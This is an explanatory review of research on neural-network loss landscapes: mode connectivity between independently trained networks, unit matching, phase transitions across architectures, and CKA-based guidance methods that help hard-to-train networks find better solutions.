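In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) found that established methods for connecting trained networks were less reliable than their reputation suggests. They ran AutoNEB, which starts with a straight path and bends it step by step, on four pairs of small ResNet-20 classifiers. The highest training losses along the four paths were 0.52, 0.54, 1.54 and 1.65, compared with about 0.01 for a well-trained network and 2.3 for an untrained one.

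Tian and colleagues also found a problem in the published code for Garipov and colleagues' curve method. The training script uses the same random seed every time unless the user changes a setting, so two runs start from identical weights. When Tian and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks this way, the cosine similarity between the networks' weights ranged from 0.45 to 0.98 across layers. With different seeds, the similarity was close to zero. When they used the curve method to connect two networks trained with different seeds, the loss along the path rose above 1.15.

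Yang and colleagues used the same curve method, but they describe their runs as starting from random weights. A shared seed would not undermine the evidence for barriers in narrow networks, since it would have made the networks look better connected than independent ones. A weak search for curves could weaken that evidence, because it would have made the networks look worse connected than they are.

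Tian and colleagues' own method moves one network towards the other a few layers at a time. Each round has four operations:

1. Move the chosen layers a small distance towards the destination network.
2. Rescale their weights to restore the original spread.
3. Train briefly, until the loss is back below a threshold.
4. Rescale again, and start the next round from there.

Rescaling is necessary because averaging unrelated weights shrinks them. The average of two independent sets of weights with equal variance has half that variance. The method usually starts with the layers nearest the input and adds later layers in order.

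The search worked on every architecture that Tian and colleagues tried, including several recent image classifiers and a small vision transformer. For three of the architectures, they repeated it on at least ten pairs of independently trained CIFAR-10 networks, and the training loss stayed below 0.1 throughout. With extra tuning, they found a path between two ResNet-18 networks on which the training loss never exceeded 0.006. When they moved all the ResNet-18's layers at once, the search ran into a barrier and stopped making progress.

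They also connected networks trained with different amounts of weight decay, and networks in unusually sharp minima. They suggest that all solutions SGD finds for a given task and architecture may belong to a single connected low-loss region, but say that no existing theory establishes this.

Some theory also links greater width to connected minima, under strong assumptions. A result by Quynh Nguyen, which Yang and colleagues cite, applies to networks with more units in one hidden layer than there are training examples. In such networks, for any chosen loss level, all the weight settings with loss below that level form one connected region. For CIFAR-10, the layer would need more than 50,000 units. However, Kuditipudi and colleagues constructed a two-layer network in which extra units do not connect all the minima.

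The new method does not show that the barriers in Phase III are not real, because Tian and colleagues used architectures at their standard widths, while Phase III consists of ResNets that are narrow for their data. They also selected a harder case, a pair of transformers that AutoNEB had failed to connect. Their method found a path between the two, but the training loss along it rose as high as 0.3.

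Training may also not be able to follow a low-loss path, even where one exists. Tian and colleagues estimate that the search for a path between two ResNet-18 networks took at least as much computation as 3,584 passes through the training data, while training either network took 30. The search also had a known endpoint from the start, whereas gradient descent has no such target and, where the loss is constant, no slope to follow. Test loss rose along the ResNet-18 path even though training loss stayed low, so networks along a connecting path need not perform as well on test data as those at its ends.

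### Reordering the units

Some barriers come only from the arbitrary order of the units, so unit matching removes them without a curved path. It compares each hidden unit of one network with each unit in the same layer of the other, for example by the correlation of their activations. It then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation and reorders the second network's units to match, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. In a deep network, reordering one layer also rearranges the weights going into the next, so the reordering has to be consistent from layer to layer.

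Between the difference network and its swapped copy, units that compute the same function have a correlation of 1, and units that compute different functions have a correlation of −⅓. The correlations sum to 2 for the correct pairing and −⅔ for the wrong one. Reordering the copy's units to match the correct pairing makes the two lists of weights identical, so the loss barrier falls from 0.5 to 0.

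CKA does not depend on the order of a network's units, so a low CKA score is neither the result of, nor evidence for, a loss barrier that disappears when the units are reordered.

The difference network and the sum network compute different functions, and reordering their hidden units does not lower the loss barrier between them. Halfway along the straight line between their weights, the loss is 0.53 for either pairing of the hidden units. A curved low-loss path might still connect them, particularly if the networks had spare units.

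Independently trained networks fall between these two cases, since their units match only approximately. Ainsworth and colleagues used unit matching to connect very wide ResNets, trained independently on CIFAR-10, by a straight line with no barrier. Matching works less well for narrow networks. In *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to networks from every phase and then averaged the matched weights. This merging still reduced performance where curved paths had negative connectivity.

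That agreement between two quite different techniques is the best evidence that narrow networks are separated by loss barriers. It is not conclusive, because both techniques could miss a low-loss path for the same reason. Narrow networks have few spare units, which makes it harder both to bend a path around high loss and to find a good match for every unit.

### The phases in other kinds of network

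Schürholt and colleagues also tested how widely the phases occur. They trained about 2,500 networks in 12 collections, ten of them image classifiers, one of GPT-2 language models and one of networks that solve a physics equation. Each collection varied load and temperature, with three seeds per setting. All the phases appeared in every collection, although their boundaries moved with the architecture and the task. (Their list of phases swaps the labels IV-A and IV-B.)

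The physics networks and GPT-2 were exceptions to the usual pattern. The best physics networks were in sharp minima instead of flat ones. For GPT-2, Schürholt and colleagues had to compute connectivity from the loss rather than the share of wrong answers, which made the measurements noisier, so the evidence on barriers is weaker for language models than for image classifiers.

In *A Three-regime Model of Network Pruning*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) used the same measurements to make decisions about training. Pruning removes most of a trained network's weights, and the smaller network is then usually retrained to recover its accuracy. Load here depended on the share of weights that remained, and temperature depended on how the original network was trained. Fewer passes through the data and smaller batches counted as a higher temperature.

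They found three regimes: networks that were poorly connected and dissimilar, well connected but dissimilar, and well connected and similar. Test error was generally lowest in the third. As in Yang and colleagues' work, some pairs of dissimilar networks had a loss barrier between them and others did not.

With 5%, 7% or 10% of the weights left, connectivity was poor, and stopping the original training early lowered the final test error. With 14%, 20% or 40% left, connectivity was good, and training to completion was better. In these six cases, one measurement of connectivity predicted which way to adjust the training, without a search over many settings.

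Zhou and colleagues also used CKA to tune an optimiser, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Before each update, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then uses the slope at that point to update the original weights. A large ρ helped heavily pruned networks but slightly harmed lightly pruned ones. Choosing the ρ that gave the highest CKA between retrained copies produced the lowest test error at every pruning level compared.

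CKA was a useful signal in practice here, but we can infer little from this result about independently trained networks, because Zhou and colleagues made each pair by retraining two copies of one pruned network with different random noise. Low CKA between the copies shows that retraining is unstable. The study also compared test error, so it does not show that networks with low CKA could have reached a lower training loss.

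### Choosing an optimiser by regime

The most direct attempt to relate optimisers to regimes is in scientific machine learning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, studied several kinds of network that model physical systems, including physics-informed networks, whose loss penalises violations of a known equation at chosen points. They used training and test error, rather than CKA, to sort the results into well-trained, under-trained (both errors high) and over-trained (only the test error high) regimes.

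One test problem is a wave moving at speed β, with the exact solution sin(x − βt). Higher speeds are harder to learn. With L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates curvature from past steps, training broke down at a β of about 25. With the augmented Lagrangian method, which enforces the equation more and more strictly, it broke down at about 50. Curriculum learning, which starts with a slow wave and gradually speeds it up, reached a similar limit and gave lower test errors when there were few points.

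Another method, NNCG, continues from the L-BFGS solution and uses a more detailed estimate of the curvature. Where networks already trained well, it cut the training loss by roughly 60%, and it cut the test error by about half when data were limited. It helped little on the hardest problems and was often unstable there, and no method was best in every regime.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether choosing a method based on the measured regime beats using a fixed optimiser. Zhou and colleagues' tuning of SAM comes closest, but it adjusted only one setting of one optimiser. The methods Wang and colleagues compared also ran for very different numbers of steps. L-BFGS ran for up to 2,000 steps on the wave problem, while the augmented Lagrangian method had 50 rounds of 2,000 steps and curriculum learning had 140 such rounds. More steps might not have helped L-BFGS, which often stops early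 because it cannot find an acceptable step size, but the gains cannot all be attributed to the choice of method.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a loss barrier was responsible for poor solutions. For a wave with β = 40, they compared a network trained with L-BFGS and one trained with the augmented Lagrangian method. The L-BFGS network had a fairly low training loss but gave a physically wrong answer, while the other had a much lower loss and was accurate. They connected the two networks with a Bézier curve and found no barrier along it.

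This result comes from a single pair of networks, and a path without a barrier can still be narrow or badly conditioned, with slopes that differ enormously between directions. The Hessians of these physics networks had some eigenvalues above 1,000, compared with about 10 for a ResNet-18, which makes it hard to find one step size that suits every direction. Even so, L-BFGS had stopped at a worse solution when a path with no rise in loss led to a better one.

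## Using CKA to steer training towards solutions it otherwise misses

Changing the loss, like changing the optimiser, can reveal solutions that a training run missed. Guidance, the method from *Training the Untrainable*, adds a loss term that pulls a network's representations towards those of a second network during training. The second network is not used afterwards. If the first network then has a lower training loss on its task than it reaches unaided, ordinary training missed a better setting of its weights. This is true however guidance works, but whether a loss barrier was in the way depends on the mechanism.

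### Adding CKA to the training loss

Subramaniam and colleagues call the network in training the target and the fixed one the guide. Both receive the same batch of inputs, and gradient descent adjusts the target's weights θ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \sum_i \big[1 - \mathrm{CKA}(T_i(\theta),\, G_i)\big]$$

where $T_i$ holds the activations of one target layer and $G_i$ those of its partner in the guide. The partners are spread evenly, so in a 50-layer target with an 18-layer guide, every second or third layer has one. The two designs can be quite different, because CKA doesn't need layers of equal width.

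With network A from the cat and dog example as the target and network B as the guide, the CKA of 0.47 adds 0.53 to the loss. A can remove this penalty by changing its strengths from 2 and 1 to 1 and 2, and its next layer can compensate, so the task loss need not change. Guidance can therefore change how a network encodes a function without changing the function itself, and it lowers the task loss only if it changes the course of training.

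One way it could do so is by giving each paired layer its own gradient. In ordinary training, the error signal for the first of 50 layers has to pass back through the other 49 and may fade on the way. The added term is also strong because no coefficient scales it down. With 18 pairs of layers it can reach 18, whereas the usual classification loss for guessing evenly among 1,000 labels is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

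### Three image classifiers that train badly

Subramaniam and colleagues tried guidance on three networks that do poorly on ImageNet. Two are fully connected: every unit receives every activation from the previous layer, so their design does not reflect the layout of an image. One of these is deep, with 50 blocks of 2,048 units, and the other is wide, with three blocks of 8,192. The third network is ResNet-50 without its shortcut connections, which is similar to He and colleagues' plain 34-layer network but deeper.

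ResNet-18 guided the fully connected networks, and ResNet-50 guided the third network. Each guide had a trained version and one with random weights. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of validation images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses, with standard errors over five seeds.

| Target | No guide | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep fully connected | 1.65 ± 0.51 | 7.50 ± 1.51 | 13.10 ± 0.72 |
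| Wide fully connected | 34.09 ± 1.21 | 43.01 ± 0.92 | 39.47 ± 0.31 |
| Deep convolutional, no shortcuts | 70.02 ± 1.52 | 78.91 ± 2.16 | 68.17 ± 2.54 |

The untrained ResNet-18 has a top-5 accuracy of 0.24%, no better than guessing, but it was the better guide for the deep fully connected network. It can't pass on anything about labels, but its design still affects which pictures it represents as similar. A convolutional layer applies the same detectors at every position, even when the detectors are random, so two pictures that differ by a small shift tend to get related activations. A fully connected layer with random weights lacks this tendency.

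Only a trained guide improved the convolutional target's accuracy. The target's CKA was higher with the untrained guide than with the trained one, so closer agreement with a guide is not enough to improve accuracy. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest that an untrained ResNet-50 represents images much as this target already does, which would leave little to transfer.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

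They also paired recurrent networks with transformers on three sequence tasks. In copying, the network reproduces a sequence of numbers from 1 to 10. In parity, it decides whether a string of up to 50 bits contains an even number of ones. The third is next-word prediction on Wikipedia text, scored by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss), where lower is better.

| Task | Target | Guide's own result | No guide | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
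|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying (accuracy) | Recurrent | 97% | 14.35% | 23.27% | 42.56% |
| Parity (accuracy) | Transformer | 100% | 71.98% | 78.49% | 70.38% |
| Next word (perplexity) | Recurrent | 34.15 | 69.19 | 40.01 | 59.61 |

A recurrent network reached 43% on copying when trained with a guide, so at least some of this architecture's trouble with the task came from training. Earlier researchers usually attributed that trouble to a basic limit on what recurrent networks can memorise. The parity result is much weaker, because the gain of 6.5 points is less than twice its standard error.

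On next-word prediction, the trained guide lowered the average loss from 4.24 to 3.69, most of the way to the transformer's 3.53. The untrained guide lowered it only to 4.09, so most of this improvement depended on what the transformer had learned.

### Failing to fit and failing to generalise

All of these scores come from held-out data, so a poor score could reflect either underfitting or overfitting, and only underfitting is relevant to the fourth step of the inference.

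The convolutional network without shortcuts underfits, and the recurrent network's training loss on Wikipedia text levels off early. These are the clearest cases of a network failing to fit its training data, and in both the trained guide helped most. The fully connected networks are harder to classify. Subramaniam and colleagues describe the deep one as overfitting almost immediately, but they also blame vanishing gradients, which would stop it from fitting the training data. When they trained it on CIFAR-10 with squared error, its loss stalled without a guide and kept falling with an untrained one.

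Guidance improved the fit to the training data across the image experiments, so there were better solutions than the ones the unguided runs found. But those runs tested only a particular form of ordinary training. Subramaniam and colleagues did not train to convergence, try other optimisers or use a learning-rate schedule. They tested five step sizes for each network and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, which may not be the one that fits the training data best. Guidance may therefore only have sped up slow training.

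### Removing the guide early

If guidance worked by continually restraining the target network, removing the guide should remove the benefit. Subramaniam and colleagues tested this on the deep fully connected network by dropping the CKA term after 150 steps. At 256 images per step, that is about 3% of the way through the first of 100 passes over ImageNet.

The network still did not overfit. Its validation loss continued to follow its training loss, which was lower than without guidance. The penalty was absent for nearly all of training, so it can't have been holding the weights in place. The guide must have moved them to a point from which ordinary training works better. Subramaniam and colleagues chose 150 steps arbitrarily and did not look for the smallest number that works. *GIM* (Duitama Cortes, 2025) develops the idea into an initialisation method for fully connected image classifiers.

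Subramaniam, Katz and Cheung (2026), in *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior*, moved all of the alignment to before training. They aligned the upper half of each target's layers with an untrained guide, discarded the guide, and then trained the target on its task. Aligning ResNet-18 with an untrained ResNet-152 raised its top-1 accuracy (the percentage of images for which its top-ranked label is correct) from 68.16% to 71.71%. Deeper guides generally helped more, and guides shallower than the target left accuracy about the same or slightly lower. The aligned networks had three to six passes of alignment and 100 of training, while the baseline had 101 of training, so a little of the gain could come from the extra passes.

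They also worked out why the starting arrangement affects training. Let H hold the activations of the last hidden layer for a batch of inputs, and let V be the output weights, which start at zero. The outputs are F = HV. If G is the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs, the first step of size η gives

$$V_1 = -\eta H^\top G, \qquad F_1 = HV_1 = -\eta\, HH^\top G = -\eta K G$$

so the first change in the outputs depends on the network only through its Gram matrix K. For example, suppose the centred activations of networks A and B feed an output that should be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with half the squared error as the loss. After one step, the outputs in A are 16η times the correct answers, and those in B only 4η times. A starts learning to tell cats from dogs four times as fast, and B has the same advantage in telling day from night.

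This argument covers only the start of training, and CKA fixes the shape of K but not its size. But the argument describes how guidance can help without any barrier. Both A and B can reach zero loss on either task, and the arrangement affects how soon they do.

### Replacing a network one layer at a time

In *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) start from a complete guide network and replace its layers one by one with layers of another kind. After each replacement, they train the new layer and all earlier replacements to lower 1 − CKA with the original guide's activations, while the remaining guide layers stay fixed. This alignment uses no labels. Once every layer has been replaced and aligned, they train the whole network on the task.

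The baseline network has the same final design as the aligned network, but it starts from random weights and trains on the task for as many steps as the aligned network's alignment and task training combined. The first three rows below give ImageNet top-1 accuracy, and the last two give perplexity. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, and its replacement layers process each image patch separately.

| Conversion | Trained guide's own result | Baseline | Converted from trained guide | Converted from untrained guide |
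|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to fully connected | 69.66% | 40.01% | 62.12% | 60.85% |
| DINOv2 to separate patches | 81.03% | 68.72% | 72.56% | 70.39% |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 76.13% | 68.90% | 73.81% | 71.61% |
| GPT-2 to recurrent | 37.50 | 119.44 | 50.58 | 58.26 |
| GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Small | 22.05 | 28.01 | 24.98 | 25.10 |

Part of the 22-point gap for the fully connected network may be due to overfitting in the baseline. The 20 alignment stages add up to 1,105 passes through the data, followed by 100 passes of task training. A baseline with the same number of steps therefore sees the labelled images about 1,200 times and has many chances to memorise them. Direct training can also do better than 40%. Subramaniam and colleagues cite an earlier result of 51.5% for a fully connected design with heavy data augmentation, though this is still well below 62%.

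The recurrent conversion is better evidence of a failure to fit. Its perplexities come from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, so late overfitting can't explain the baseline's 119.44. The converted design replaces each attention layer with two recurrent layers, which makes it much deeper than the five-layer recurrent network in the guidance experiments. That network reached 69.19 unaided. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups use different sequence lengths, but a deeper network doing so much worse than a shallower one resembles He and colleagues' 34-layer case.

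The order of alignment made a large difference, even with the total number of steps held equal:

| Schedule | Treatment of the new layers | Fully connected, accuracy | Recurrent, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | Train the newest layer with all earlier ones | 62.12% | 50.58 |
| Joint | Replace and train all layers at once | 57.98% | 57.69 |
| Independent | Fit each layer alone on the guide's activations, then assemble | 45.10% | 100.94 |
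| Sequential | Fit each layer in turn, then freeze it | 30.73% | 121.36 |
| No alignment | Train on the task only | 40.01% | 119.44 |

Joint alignment gives most of the benefit. Under the sequential schedule, errors in the frozen layers carry over to each later layer. The result is worse than no alignment, so alignment doesn't always improve a network's starting weights.

### What the guide passes on

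A trained guide might help because of what it has learned or because of its architecture, and an untrained guide isolates the effect of architecture. The untrained guide gave 94% of the trained guide's improvement in the conversion from ResNet-18 to a fully connected network, and 89% in that from GPT-2 to a recurrent network. Between much more similar designs, the figure was 55% for ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 but 96% for GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Small, so how similar the two designs are does not predict how much the guide's learned knowledge matters.

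Knowledge distillation trains one network to imitate another's outputs. When Subramaniam and colleagues used it instead of CKA during the conversion to a fully connected network, accuracy was 59.13% with a trained guide but 31.11%, below the baseline, with an untrained one. An untrained network's outputs are useless for the task, but its hidden layers still arrange the inputs in a way that another network can copy.

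This copying does not require CKA. For the recurrent conversion, a variant that fits a linear map from each target layer to its partner reached a perplexity of about 45 with either a trained or an untrained guide, slightly better than CKA's 50.58. Several methods, including distillation from a trained guide, can therefore find solutions that training from scratch misses. With an untrained guide, only the methods that act on the hidden layers found such solutions.

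Another possibility is that any extra constraint would have helped, whatever the guide. The evidence is mostly against this. Aligning ResNet-18 with an untrained fully connected or recurrent network, neither of which suits images, lowered its accuracy by one or two points. In the guidance experiments, the choice of guide also affected which mistakes the target made. Subramaniam and colleagues trained the deep fully connected network with either a ResNet-18 or a vision transformer as guide, then measured error consistency, which is how much two networks agree on which images they get right, beyond what their accuracies imply:

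$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two accuracies and $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. Two networks that are each right on 10% of images would agree on 82% by chance, so an agreement of 91% gives κ = 0.5. Error consistency between the two guided networks was about the same as between the two guides. A generic restraint on the weights would probably not produce this match.

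### Which estimator the experiments used

Nearly all of these experiments used the standard CKA estimator on batches of 256 inputs. The sampling bias is severe at that batch size, since unrelated Gaussian layers of 2,048 units, the width of the deep fully connected network, would score 0.89. The bias can change what the added loss term rewards, but it can't produce a false gain in accuracy, because accuracy isn't calculated from CKA.

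| Experiment | Similarity in the loss |
|---|---|
| Guidance, main results | Standard linear CKA |
| Guidance, one check | Representational similarity analysis |
| Network of Theseus, GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Small | Debiased linear CKA |
| Network of Theseus, other CKA conversions | Standard linear CKA |
| Alignment before training only | Standard linear CKA, or a measure based on nearest neighbours |

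One of the guidance controls probably depended on the bias. Subramaniam and colleagues gave an untrained ResNet-18 fresh random noise at every step while the deep fully connected network still received images. This also prevented overfitting, although the training loss was higher and the accuracy lower than when both networks received images. They interpret the result as the transfer of an architectural tendency without information about the images.

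A simpler explanation is that the CKA term acted as an ordinary regulariser in this control, and did so only because the CKA estimator is biased. The guide's noise is unrelated to the target's images, so on average CKA is only at its chance level, which depends on how many directions each network's activations effectively use. Training can raise that level only by spreading the target's variance over more directions. Debiased CKA averages zero for unrelated inputs whatever the target does, so repeating the control with it would test this explanation.

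Bias is unlikely to also explain the main results. Representational similarity analysis, which normally leaves out each input's comparison with itself, raised the deep network's top-5 accuracy to 11.02% with a trained guide and 11.74% with an untrained one. In one set of alignments in *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior*, both networks received the same noise, so their inputs corresponded, and every target still improved.

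The standard estimator's bias caused a problem in one conversion. Randomly initialised GPT-2 Small blocks already scored 0.98 against trained GPT-2 Large blocks, which left almost nothing to optimise. Subramaniam and colleagues traced the high scores to the diagonals of the Gram matrices and switched to debiased CKA for that pair. In other conversions, debiased CKA did no better or somewhat worse than the standard estimator.

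A high starting score can also come from real similarity. Two untrained vision transformers that divide images into patches of different sizes started with a CKA score of about 0.95, and aligning them with CKA hardly improved accuracy. Aligning them with the nearest-neighbour measure improved it more clearly. Subramaniam and colleagues conclude that the two networks arrange images similarly overall but differ in which images they place close together. But the study used the standard estimator, so some of the 0.95 may be due to bias.

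### Different architectures and different seeds

These experiments provide good evidence that gradient descent can miss better solutions that a network's own weights can express. They provide very little evidence about why independently trained networks are dissimilar, because the guide almost always has a different architecture from the target. No unguided run came close to the better solution. The fully connected baseline's accuracy of 40.01% has a standard error of 1.44 over five seeds, so single runs varied by roughly three points, while the converted network did 22 points better.

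A shared failure like this need not lower the CKA between seeds, because five runs could all stall in the same way and end with similar representations. Their high CKA would not indicate that a better solution existed. Conversely, the narrow networks in Yang and colleagues' poorly connected phase had low CKA and apparent barriers between them, even though their training loss was already close to zero.

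The closest approach to a test on seeds is the set of controls in which guide and target had the same design but different random weights:

| Network | Top-1 accuracy, no alignment | Aligned by CKA with an untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10 | 60.88% | 61.02% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.16% | 69.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.43% | 74.50% |
| ResNet-101 | 76.11% | 76.16% |
| ResNet-152 | 77.05% | 77.09% |

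Aligning the target network with an untrained network from another seed made almost no difference. This is at most weak evidence against a role for seeds, because untrained networks of the same design tend to be similar already, and gains in these experiments were larger when alignment changed the target more. A trained guide from another seed would differ more from the target. Yang and Park's weak transformers improved on a new task after imitating a stronger one from another seed, but their original training loss was already nearly as low as the strong network's.

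A direct test would start with two networks of the same narrow architecture, trained from different seeds, that have low CKA with each other, a loss barrier on the best path found between them, and training losses still well above zero. Comparing a run in which one network guides the other with an unguided run of equal length would show whether greater similarity leads to a lower training loss. A third run, guided by an untrained copy, would show whether any improvement depends on the guiding network's solution or is a general effect of the CKA term.
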